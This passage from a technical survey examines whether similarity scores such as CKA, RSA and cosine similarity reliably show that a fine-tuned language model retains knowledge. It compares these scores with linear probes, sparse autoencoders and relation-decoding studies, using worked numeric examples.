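The cause is squaring. The squares of the base model's first coordinate add up to 400 and those of its second to 4, and CKA squares these totals again, to 160,000 and 16. The second coordinate therefore carries 1% of the variance but only 0.01% of the weight in the score. More generally, suppose fine-tuning deletes some of a layer's principal directions (the uncorrelated directions of variation that principal component analysis finds) and leaves the others alone. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, then

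$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{1-p},\qquad p=\frac{\sum_{\text{deleted}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}$$

CKA stays above 0.95 as long as $p$ is below 0.0975, however many directions have gone.

Learning something new can also lower the score. Suppose the base model leaves a third coordinate at zero, and fine-tuning on legal contracts sets it to 20, −20, −20 and 20 to mark who has signed a publishing contract. The first two coordinates don't change, but CKA drops to 0.24.

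| Change to the base vectors | Linear CKA | Mean cosine | RSA, Euclidean | Procrustes | Old distinctions a new probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the second coordinate | 0.99995 | 0.995 | 0.87 | 0.01 | Profession only |
| Rescale both coordinates | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.60 | Both |
| Add a third coordinate | 0.24 | 0.45 | −0.5 | 1.10 | Both |

All four scores rate the erasure as the mildest of the three changes, though it is the only one that destroyed anything. (Procrustes is again the squared distance after scaling, so 0 is a perfect match.)

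Harmless changes can produce low scores beyond tiny examples. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks computing the same function can have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero when one network scales its features differently or contains many copies of some features. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a similar result for irrelevant noise. If the original representation has $k$ dimensions and there are $P$ inputs, enough noise lowers CKA to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ or below, which is about 0.05 for 25 dimensions and 10,000 inputs.

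A low score after rescaling may still be a useful warning that the model's behaviour has changed, because if the next layer kept its old weights, it would receive the profession signal at a tenth of its former strength.

### What a high score implies about a linear probe

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out exactly how similarity scores relate to information that a linear probe can read. Let $z$ be a target, meaning one number for each of the $n$ inputs, such as +1 for a living person and −1 for a dead one. The probe chooses weights $w$ to maximise

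$$\frac{1}{n}z^\top Xw-\frac12 w^\top G\,w$$

The first term rewards predictions $Xw$ that agree with the target, and the second is a penalty whose form depends on the matrix $G$. If the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, so that $G=bI$, the best weights are $X^\top z/(nb)$ and the predictions are $XX^\top z/(nb)$. The fine-tuned model's predictions have the same form, with $Y$ in place of $X$. Averaged over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and equally variable, the inner product of the two sets of predictions is proportional to $\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)$. Normalizing this average by each model's agreement with itself gives linear CKA, which therefore measures how much the two models' probes agree, on average, over random labellings of the inputs.

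In the erased example, leaving out constants, the base model's probe predicts $400z$ when $z$ is profession and $4z$ when $z$ is who is alive. The fine-tuned model's probe still predicts $400z$ for profession but predicts 0 for who is alive. The second task has failed completely, but the base model's predictions for it were so small that the failure hardly affects the average.

This result depends on an unusual kind of probe. Ordinary least squares would increase the weight on a small coordinate until the predictions fit the target. Harvey and colleagues show that the penalty corresponding to least squares, with $G$ equal to the covariance matrix of $X$, turns the average into the mean squared correlation from CCA. This mean is 1 for the rescaled vectors, and 0.5 for the erased ones if the vanished coordinate counts as a correlation of zero. CCA gives the right result in both cases, but only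 because there are more inputs than coordinates.

Even with a better penalty, an average over all possible probes is little help in judging whether a model retains a single fact. A developer who wants to know whether the model still links the composer Ilse Varnholt to the town of Corrow cares about only one labelling of the sentences. Most random labellings don't correspond to any question someone would ask. The average can be 0.98 when agreement is perfect on nearly all labellings but absent on the one that tests the link to Corrow.

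Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst targets. The worst case can't provide the guarantee a developer would want, because a probe on centred data always predicts zero for a target that is the same for every input. The worst-case agreement is therefore never above zero, even between a model and itself. Harvey and colleagues suggest that future work could use fixed sets of targets chosen for the networks being compared.

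Procrustes distance is somewhat stricter than CKA. Harvey and colleagues prove that when the representations are scaled to match the probe's penalty, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the two models' probes. But a small average difference need not mean a small distance if the models differ along many directions. *Contravariance Theory* shows that high CKA implies high similarity on a scaled Procrustes measure and on ridge regression from one representation to the other. Like CKA, though, these measures give more weight to directions with high variance. In the erased example, 99% of the base model's variance is intact, but the living and the dead differed only in the 1% that was removed.

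### Where probes and CKA have disagreed

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* tested a counterpart of the erased coordinate in BERT, an early transformer language model. The researchers deleted the principal directions of BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest, and after each deletion fitted a probe to classify the sentiment of sentences. They counted a change as detectable once the similarity score showed a larger difference than it did between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA detected no change until 97% of the directions were gone, leaving about 23 of 768. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Procrustes distance detected a change after 85% of the directions were gone, when accuracy was 70%.

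Two separately trained models are a lenient baseline, though. A researcher comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version would expect a much higher score and might notice the deletions sooner. The experiment is better evidence that CKA is more sensitive to the loss of large directions than small ones, whatever they encode.

Researchers have found the opposite error in image classifiers. In the two-task experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues, CKA fell steadily from the early layers to the late ones, which they interpreted as mild forgetting in the early layers and extreme forgetting in the late ones. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* repeated the training but measured forgetting with probes. The table shows the change in probe accuracy on the first task, in percentage points, for two network designs, beside the earlier CKA values.

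| Network and block | CKA | Change in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet 0 | 0.97 | +1.08 |
| ResNet 1 | 0.93 | +1.26 |
| ResNet 2 | 0.88 | −0.28 |
| ResNet 3 | 0.78 | −1.12 |
| ResNet 4 | 0.31 | −1.08 |
| ResNet 5 | 0.22 | −5.72 |
| VGG 0 | 0.95 | −1.08 |
| VGG 1 | 0.93 | −1.08 |
| VGG 2 | 0.85 | −2.90 |
| VGG 3 | 0.66 | −6.06 |

In the first two ResNet blocks, CKA fell below 1 even though the features became slightly better for the old task. ResNet block 4 had a CKA of only 0.31 but lost about one point, as much as the first VGG block lost with a CKA of 0.95. Within each network, layers with lower CKA mostly had larger losses, so CKA was a fair guide to which layers had lost most, but not to how much they had lost. Using it to compare the two designs would have been misleading, since the last VGG block had more than twice the CKA of ResNet block 4 and nearly six times the loss. The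 comparison between CKA and loss is a little loose because the CKA values and probe results come from separate training runs.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, give a more general reason for misleadingly low scores. Keep a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs where they are, with $\rho$ at most one half, and move all the others a distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

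$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\text{mean of the unmoved vectors}\rVert^2}{\text{mean squared length of all vectors}}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{eff}}=(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$ is the effective number of dimensions. The formula also covers a single outlier, with $\rho=1/n$, because after centring, moving one input away from the rest is the same as moving the rest away from it. With 10,000 inputs, 25 effective dimensions and an outlier whose vector originally had ordinary length, the limit is about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 vectors have not changed relative to one another.

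In one experiment on a network that classified small photographs, researchers moved the representations of all the images in one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations fell towards 0, yet a single linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. In another experiment, they retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its own layers. Accuracy started at 85.9% and stayed above 85% when they raised all the scores, lowered them all, or arranged them into a picture of a Christmas tree.

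Ordinary fine-tuning would not produce a similarity map shaped like a Christmas tree, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. But fine-tuning seems quite likely to shift the representations of a subset of inputs. For example, fine-tuning on code could shift the representations of every prompt that contains code and leave the rest unchanged. Centring would not remove such a shift.

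### A few enormous coordinates

The weighting problem is worse in language models because a few coordinates in their hidden states can be far larger than the rest. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes massive activations, which occur only at specific tokens, from outlier dimensions, which take extreme values for most inputs. It finds that many modern models have outlier dimensions in their last layer, and that these dimensions mainly serve to predict frequent words.

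*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that, in an earlier generation of language models, between one and five dimensions accounted for most of the variation in cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. Removing one of them often changed which pairs of tokens counted as similar. The models' behaviour depended on these dimensions much less than the similarity scores did. The dimensions seemed to be involved in only a small part of the models' processing, such as handling punctuation and position.

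The problem varies widely between models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and in models with such large values in their middle layers, only one or two principal directions account for 50–90% of the variance in those layers. In Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the largest values are 30 to 40 and occur in the final layers, and it takes hundreds of directions to account for the same share of the variance.

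The formula for deleted directions shows how a dominant direction affects CKA. Suppose one direction carries 90% of a layer's variance and a hundred others share the remaining 10% equally. The squared shares are 0.81 for the large direction and 100 × 0.001² = 0.0001 for the others combined. If fine-tuning deleted all hundred small directions, CKA would be √(0.81/0.8101), or 0.9999. If the large direction carried only half the variance, CKA would still be 0.995. A CKA of 0.99 in a middle layer of a model like Qwen2.5-1.5B is therefore very weak evidence that anything besides one or two directions has survived, though the same score in Llama-3-8B would be stronger evidence.

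Researchers also usually calculate raw cosine similarity without centring, so a large constant coordinate can inflate the score. For example, if a hidden state had one coordinate fixed at 100 and a thousand others of size 1, and fine-tuning scrambled the thousand completely, the cosine between the old and new vectors would still be about 10,000/11,000, or 0.91.

The effect of massive activations on the similarity score depends on which tokens the researcher compares. Giving every token its own row includes these activations, and the contrast between a few special tokens and the rest can then dominate the score. Comparing only the last token of each person's name may avoid them.

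### Nearly identical vectors with different features

Two vectors with a cosine close to 1 can still differ considerably, even when neither has a giant coordinate. If they have equal length and a cosine of 0.96, their difference is 28% as long as either vector, since √(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.28.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) examined what such a difference might contain. Chopra fine-tuned four separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, one each on logical relations between sentences, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. On held-out examples from each task, the average cosine between hidden states before and after fine-tuning was at least 0.960 in all three layers tested.

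Chopra then passed the same hidden states through sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (up to 262,144 features here, for a layer with 1,152 coordinates). Researchers can often describe these features in words. The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model and did not change during fine-tuning. For the sentence task, the cosine between feature activations before and after fine-tuning was 0.874 at layer 7, compared with 0.996 for the raw hidden states, and 0.557 at layer 22, compared with 0.960. At layer 22, the feature cosine was 0.708 for the mathematics copy, 0.707 for the refusal copy, and 0.873 for the tool-calling copy, which was trained on only 50 examples.

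Part of this gap must arise because the autoencoders set a feature to zero whenever it falls below a threshold, so a small change in strength can look like a disappearance. Suppose a hidden state consists of one feature at 10 and twenty unrelated ones at 1.1, with a threshold of 1. If fine-tuning weakens each of the twenty to 0.9, the raw cosine is 0.997 but the cosine between feature activations is 0.90, much like the values at layer 7. The twenty features remain in the hidden state at over 80% of their old strength, and a probe could read them easily. Comparing the drop after fine-tuning with the drop caused by a random change of the same length would be useful.

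The specific features that changed are more worrying for retention. Chopra shifted the base model's hidden states along the main directions of change and recorded which features switched on or off. For every task, some of these features were narrow and unrelated to the training task. A switched feature doesn't show that the model has forgotten a fact, but it suggests that fine-tuning on one subject disturbs others, at a scale that raw cosine similarity barely registers.

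Such results could also mean that the features survive and the model uses them on different inputs. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature Drift* that autoencoders trained on base models reconstruct the hidden states of chat models about as well as those of the base models, even though the two sets differ systematically. They conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than adding new ones. In a case study of refusal, they identified base-model features that had come to activate on harmful instructions in the chat model, and confirmed by intervention that these features help cause refusals. If they are right, low similarity between feature activations may show only that the model uses existing features on different inputs.

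Good reconstruction, however, suggests only that fine-tuning added little that the old dictionary can't describe, not that the model still uses everything in the dictionary. If a chat model had lost the feature for composers' home towns, the autoencoder would leave that feature at zero and reconstruct the rest. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports something similar using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models together. Supervised fine-tuning repurposed features both models shared, but it also suppressed features only the base model had, and the models' general performance got much worse.

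*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (K, 2026) disputes the idea that fine-tuning adds little. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. K subtracted the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B from those of the same model with LoRA added, and gave the difference to autoencoders trained on the base model. The autoencoders' reconstruction error was larger than the difference itself in every layer and setting. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the autoencoders learned to reconstruct whole hidden states, and the difference between two hidden states is a much smaller vector of a kind they never saw in training. They are also nonlinear, so they could reconstruct both hidden states well and still fail on the difference.

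K also trained new autoencoders on the differences and compared their features with the base model's. The closest match for a new feature had an average cosine of only 0.07. That is about chance level, because the best of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would also have a cosine of about 0.07 with any given vector. K treats the result as slightly above chance because it takes the chance level to be about zero. A chance-level match means either that LoRA's changes are unrelated to the old features or that many of the new features never moved far from their random starting points.

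### Making the scores more informative

Most of these objections have reasonable replies. One is to standardise every coordinate to the same variance, as *All Bark and No Bite* recommends for any similarity analysis of language models. In the four-vector example, this raises CKA for the rescaled vectors from 0.02 to 1 and lowers it for the erased ones from 0.99995 to 0.71. But standardising can overcorrect. If fine-tuning had shrunk the second coordinate to 0.001 instead of zero, standardising would restore it to full size and CKA would be 1, even though the next layer would receive almost no signal from it. Standardising would also enlarge a coordinate that contained only noise.

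Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates. CKA then behaves like CCA and shares its weakness in wide layers, which Kornblith and colleagues identified.

Local measures such as neighbour overlap are another option. Suppose there are a hundred people at each of the four points, with small differences between them in other coordinates. In the base model, a person's ten nearest neighbours share that person's profession and are all alive or all dead. The erasure, which is the harmful change, mixes the living and the dead within each profession and replaces about half of the ten, so neighbour overlap would be about 0.5. It would be 1 after the harmless rescaling, which keeps all ten. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the related point that CKA can fall while neighbour overlap stays the same if fine-tuning stretches distances unevenly but keeps their order.

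In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version that had gone through prolonged reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Linear CKA, a global measure, stayed high, but a local measure, the overlap between each token's five nearest neighbours in the two models, averaged 0.455. This overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists, so roughly 63% of neighbours were shared. Chan and colleagues suspect that training grouped related reasoning steps together, which would be an improvement rather than a loss. Local measures are more sensitive to small changes than global ones, but they are no better at distinguishing improvements from losses.

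Local similarity measures also need more data. In a comparison of vision models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA stabilised with 10,000 images, while the most local version, an RBF kernel with a narrow bandwidth, needed 30,000 and depended more on which images were used. That version was also the only one unaffected by a harmless shift between two clusters in one of the tests by Davari and colleagues, who caution that it may capture only trivial relationships between very close neighbours.

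Choosing inputs that differ in the knowledge being tested can work better than changing the formula. Without the painters, the four-vector example has only the two composers, (10, 1) and (10, −1). Centring removes the 10 they share and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The rescaling turns these into (0, 10) and (0, −10), and CKA is 1. The erasure turns both into zero vectors, leaving nothing to compare. Ordinary linear CKA now handles both cases correctly, but only because the researcher knew in advance that the distinction between living and dead composers mattered. A similarity score was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

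One can also test directly whether the base model's later layers can use the fine-tuned model's hidden states. Kalb and Beyerer (2022), in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, did this with networks that label every pixel of an image. They trained a network on old categories and then on new ones, and fed its activations into the later layers of the original network. When training had penalised changes to important weights, the combined network kept about 90% of the original accuracy on the old categories, even with activations from deep in the feature-extracting layers. With plain fine-tuning it kept about 30%. The same test would be easy to run on a language model, for example by using the fine-tuned model up to layer 10 and the base model from layer 11. A good result would show that the hidden states still contain what the original layers need,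 but the fine-tuned model could still perform poorly. The penalised networks themselves did badly on the old categories because their own final layers had become biased against them.

Similarity scores are most often paired with probes, and it helps to use two. A probe fitted to the base model and then frozen tests whether the information is still where it was, while one fitted afresh to the fine-tuned model tests whether it is there at all. If both succeed, as they would after the rescaling, low CKA is probably a false alarm for that information. If only the new probe succeeds, the information has moved and later layers may be unable to use it, as when the two coordinates swapped places. If both fail, although the first worked on the base model, the information is gone or is in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

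The choice of what to probe for matters as much as the choice of inputs. Chan and colleagues found that frozen probes for the topics of news articles transferred well after reinforcement learning, but topic is a broad distinction that CKA would probably register anyway. A probe for composers' home towns would be more informative, but it has to learn from some composers and then work on others. It can work on Ilse Varnholt only if the layer represents coming from Corrow in much the same way for her as for everyone else from the town.

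## Whether the geometry of a layer records semantic relations

A similarity score compares the arrangement of hidden states, so it can predict retained knowledge only if that knowledge affects the arrangement. Researchers who call a layer's geometry "semantic" may mean any of three things:

- Words with similar meanings have hidden states that lie close together.
- A fixed rule can read a named relation, such as "capital of" or "kind of", from the hidden states, and the rule also works for words that played no part in fitting it.
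- The model uses what the rule reads when it answers a question.

The first two can each hold without the other, and neither guarantees the third. Suppose the second coordinate of the four base vectors from the earlier examples gives a person's home town instead. Ilse Varnholt, a composer from Corrow, is at (10, 1), and a composer from Tarn Abbey is at (10, −1). Two painters, one from each town, are at (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Varnholt is 2 away from the other composer and 20 away from the painter who shares her home town. The rank correlation between the six distances and a table of who shares a profession is 0.87. For a table of who shares a home town, it is exactly 0, even though the sign of the second coordinate identifies everyone's home town without error. Whether the model answers "Corrow" when asked for Varnholt's home town depends on whether its later layers use that coordinate.

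### The standard test

Most studies test for nearness. They use RSA, but with a reference table in place of a second model:

1. Build a table of similarities between the items at every layer, usually from the cosines of centred hidden states.
2. Build a reference table for the same items. It can contain people's similarity ratings, a measure of how often two words prompt the same associations, or simply a 1 for items that share a category or relation and a 0 for the rest.
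3. Correlate each layer's table with the reference, and see how the correlation changes from layer to layer.
4. Repeat the comparison with static word vectors such as FastText or Word2Vec, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. If static vectors match the reference as well as the hidden states do, the structure may reflect nothing more than which words occur together.
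5. Repeat it with scrambled context. Any agreement that survives must come from the individual words or their positions rather than from what the sentence means.

Similarities between large models' hidden states match human judgements well. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of everyday concepts and took the hidden state from which it would predict the matching word. Similarities between these hidden states correlated 0.78 with people's ratings in a standard set of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText. The hidden states also gave the right category for objects 91% of the time, compared with 78% for FastText. They were weaker on visual properties, especially colour and texture. When people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects, the model's geometry gave the same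 choice 52% of the time. Guessing would match 33% of the time, and people agreed with each other about 68% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also compared dozens of other models with LLaMA3-70B. Models with geometry closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to score higher on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. But the models differed in size and training data, and either could improve both the geometry and the test scores. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that similarity predicts knowledge when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the same size. Xu and colleagues also caution that models do not necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

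The prompt strongly affects geometry even within one model. LLaMA3-70B's geometry after 120 worked examples in the prompt correlated 0.80 with its geometry after one example and 0.97 with its geometry after 24. Changing the prompt can therefore lower RSA from 1 to 0.80 without any change to the weights.

### Word associations and hidden states

The reference can also come from the model's own behaviour. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters two word-association tasks on 5,000 common English nouns, with more than 17.5 million trials in total. In the forced-choice task, the model had to choose which two of 16 candidate nouns were most closely related to a given noun. Each noun had 313 trials, enough for every other noun to appear once as a candidate. In the free-association task, the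 model produced five words associated with a given noun, and this was repeated 126 times per noun. Two nouns counted as similar if they drew similar responses.

Schiekiera and colleagues then compared these behavioural similarities with the hidden states. The table gives the average correlation over all layers, all eight models and four types of prompt.

| Reference table | Correlation with hidden-state similarity |
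|---|---|
| Average geometry of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choice and free association used the same models and nouns, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.18 must come from the tasks. Free association lets the model answer with any word, so two nouns rarely share enough responses for a reliable comparison. A sparse reference table may therefore produce a low correlation even when the layer has semantic structure.

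The layer that correlated best with forced choice depended on the prompt. When the prompt focused on the word, for example by asking what it meant, the correlation peaked about 30% of the way up the network. When the researchers averaged each word's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences, it peaked at about 72%. Claims that meaning resides in a model's middle or late layers may therefore partly reflect the choice of prompts.

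Agreement was weaker among close neighbours. On average, only one of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states was also among its five nearest in the forced-choice data. This 20% overlap is still well above the 0.1% or so expected by chance. Schiekiera and colleagues also predicted the hidden-state similarity of held-out words. Other models' geometry and the two sets of word vectors alone explained 56.9% of the variance, and adding the model's own behaviour raised this only to 58.7%.

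The 0.74 for other models matters most for retention because it measures how much of its geometry for common nouns a model shares with the others. A fine-tuned model might match its base model about as well just by keeping what all eight models share. (Two individual models would probably match less well, since averaging seven of them smooths out their differences.) Knowledge that only some models have would have to appear in the part of the geometry that the models don't all share. The correlation with forced choice also fell from 0.47 for the most frequent third of the nouns to 0.37 for the least frequent third, and even those nouns are far more common than a minor composer's name.

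### Geometry shared across models, and the scrambled-context control

Hu, Niu and Varma (*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, 2026) examined this common structure in 23 base models from six families. They put about 300 words into six short templates. One was neutral ("Thinking of the following concept"), and the others directed attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge about it. For most pairs of models, debiased CKA stayed above 0.7 at matching relative depths, with a modest drop near the final layers.

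To test whether this agreement came from the words alone, Hu and colleagues pooled the words from all six templates and randomly reassigned them to positions in the text. This kept the tokens and positions but destroyed the meaning of the context. Agreement between models was much higher with real context than with scrambled context, and the gap grew in deeper layers. Language models also matched one another much better than they matched the static vectors of Word2Vec or GloVe.

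These controls rule out word co-occurrence as the whole explanation, but scrambling destroys grammar as well as meaning. Wu and Khosla help to separate the two. When they gave one model intact sentences and the other paraphrases, RSA fell only from 0.47 to 0.44, but when the second model received the same words in random order, RSA fell to 0.22. Agreement between models therefore survives a change of wording that keeps the meaning. However, RSA was still 0.31 when both models received lists of invented words with no meaning or grammar, so part of the agreement between language models evidently has nothing to do with semantic relations.

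The context also moves different words in different ways. Hu and colleagues measured how far and in which direction each word's hidden state moved when they replaced the neutral template with another. No single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variance in these movements. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words closely related in meaning to many others moved less. The pattern was similar enough across models that one model's movements helped predict another's for held-out words. A comparison that uses a single neutral prompt would miss these movements. Fine-tuning could leave the words' neutral positions unchanged and still change how they move in a question about music or law.

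### A relational reference before and after fine-tuning

The studies above compare fixed models. Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, measured relational structure in BERT before and after fine-tuning, using 3,600 pairs of concepts, such as "wheel" and "car", from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Each pair was classed as a category relation, a part-whole relation, or a relation of function or cause. The reference table set the distance between two pairs at 0 if they belonged to the same class and 1 if they didn't.

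Before fine-tuning, the correlation between BERT's geometry and this table was 0.04. After Gawin trained BERT to classify the pairs, the correlation rose to 0.77. That is close to the maximum, because a Spearman correlation with a table of zeros and ones can't exceed about 0.82 when there are three equal classes and no tied distances. In the fine-tuned model, the correlation began to climb steeply at layer 5 of 12 and passed 0.7 by layer 8.

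These two correlations limit how similar the models can be to each other. If one model's distances correlate 0.04 with a reference and the other's correlate 0.77 with it, then over the same items

$$\mathrm{RSA}(\text{base},\text{fine-tuned})\le 0.04\times0.77+\sqrt{(1-0.04^2)(1-0.77^2)}\approx 0.67$$

The true value could be much lower. The geometry had moved far from the base model's but had come to encode more relational structure, so a developer would have been wrong to interpret the shift as a loss of knowledge about these relations.

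Fine-tuning increased the information about relations much less than it increased the correlation. A classifier fitted to the frozen base model already identified the class of 79% of the pairs, compared with 90% for the fine-tuned model. When Gawin shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about a third, the level expected by chance, so the 79% reflected a real signal. As with the home towns of the four artists, the classes were easy to read from the base model even though pairs of the same class did not lie close together. Gawin concludes that BERT has abstract categories of relation only after supervised training. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that pairs with the same type of relation cluster together only after such training.

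Even this may be true of only one token. BERT adds a special token at the start of every input, and Gawin used that token's hidden state to represent the whole pair. Fine-tuning attached the classifier to the same token, so training rewarded the model for separating the three classes in the same hidden state that Gawin measured. The hidden states of "wheel" and "car" may have changed far less, or may already have had relational structure before fine-tuning. The distances also came from raw cosine similarity, apparently without centring. In models of BERT's generation, a few very large coordinates can dominate that measure, so the 0.04 figure may understate the structure present before fine-tuning.

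A newer model shows the same pattern with invented facts. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to memorise facts in five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author, with a different meaningless token standing for each relation. They measured clustering as the average cosine similarity between facts in the same relation minus the average between facts in different relations. Clustering rose from 0.058 in the base model to 0.191 after 20 passes through the data, then to 0.258 after one more pass of fine-tuning with ordinary questions, while the model's performance on unrelated facts held steady. The hidden states came from the last token of each prompt, which was the relation's token, so all prompts for a relation ended the same way. But the prompts were identical throughout, so the shared token alone can't explain the rise.

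### Reading a relation with a linear map

Clustering by type of relation doesn't reveal whether the model has the right mother for each child. For that, a researcher needs a rule that takes the hidden state for the child and returns the mother. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for rules of the form

$$o\approx\beta W_r s+b_r$$

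Here $s$ is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, usually in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ are the same for every subject of relation $r$. The researchers estimated them without training, by taking the derivative of the model's computation of $o$ from $s$ at eight example subjects and averaging the results. The averaged derivative underestimates how much the answer should change from one subject to another, so they scaled $W_r$ up by a factor $\beta$. Without the scaling, $b_r$ dominates and the rule gives almost the same answer for every subject.

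Any smooth function has a linear approximation near a given point. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) explains that the method assumes only that the relation is differentiable, so evidence of a linear map would have to come from success on new cases. Hernandez and colleagues tested each rule on new subjects and counted how often it gave the same first token as the full model. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the rule matched the model for more than 60% of subjects in almost half of 47 relations. It worked poorly when they applied it to the name's initial embedding, so the lower layers must add most of the information it uses. When the relation was a company's chief executive, no linear method they tried matched the model's first token more than 6% of the time, though GPT-J could name 69 chief executives correctly.

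They also tested whether the model uses this structure. Reversing the rule shows how to alter a hidden state to get a different answer. To change Miles Davis's instrument from the trumpet to the guitar, one adds

$$\Delta s=W_r^{-1}(o_{\text{guitar}}-o_{\text{trumpet}})$$

to the hidden state at his name and lets the model continue. (In practice, the researchers used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions.) For almost all relations, such edits succeeded at a higher rate than the rule predicted unedited answers. This is much better evidence of use than a correlation between tables, although the researchers had chosen the layer and the inverse for each relation to make the edits work as well as possible.

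In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the relation between athletes and their sports could be read from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then accuracy fell sharply. When the sport came right after the name in the prompt, accuracy kept improving in the later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers discard information about the current word to make room for predicting the next one. If so, comparing base and fine-tuned models at a person's name in a late layer is a poor way to check for facts about that person.

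### Why some relations are easier to read

The differences between relations persist in newer models. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that the linear rule reproduced OLMo-3-7B's answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but 7.5% of the time for a person's father. To explain the gap, they built a similar map without any information about the relation, using the neutral prompt "is known for" and other subjects of the same type. They then checked how highly this map ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated 0.74 with the success of the linear rule. A relation seems to be easy to read largely when its answer is among the things the model already associates strongly with the subject's name.

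Rohweder and colleagues checked this interpretation by having the model describe each subject freely. For some of the relations they tested, the table shows how often the true answer appeared in that description and how often it was among the neutral map's top five tokens.

| Relation | In the free description | In the map's top five |
|---|---|---|
| City to its country | 96% | 71% |
| Athlete to sport | 69% | 36% |
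| Landmark to its country | 56% | 30% |
| Country to its capital | 29% | 42% |
| Company to its headquarters | 23% | 2% |
| Person to father | 11% | 1% |
| Person to mother | 10% | 1% |

The low figures for parents are ambiguous because both columns count true answers, and the model may not have learned who many of these people's parents are.

A relation with few possible answers can also seem easier to read than it is. For a person's university, the linear rule did better than the neutral map predicted. But the test counts only the first token, and the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of the 91 people. A rule that always returned that token would be right more than half the time without distinguishing one university from another.

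When the linear rule fails on a fact, the hidden state may still contain that fact, and may even encode it linearly. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes linear probes trained on far more examples per relation than the rule's eight and tested on subjects they had not seen. The probes were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. The probes therefore read facts about companies fairly well, although the linear rule had failed completely on chief executives. The two results are only loosely comparable, since the 0.58 is an average over several relations and a trained probe can learn regularities that the model doesn't use.

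### How factual recall proceeds through the layers

Knowing everything a name's hidden state contains would not be enough to tell whether the model can answer, because answering takes further steps. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced these steps in GPT-2 and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model had completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple.

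The model's lower layers, mostly their MLPs, add information associated with a subject to the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues used that hidden state to rank words, and in the upper layers nearly half of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When they used the average of the name's initial embeddings instead, the share was about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J.

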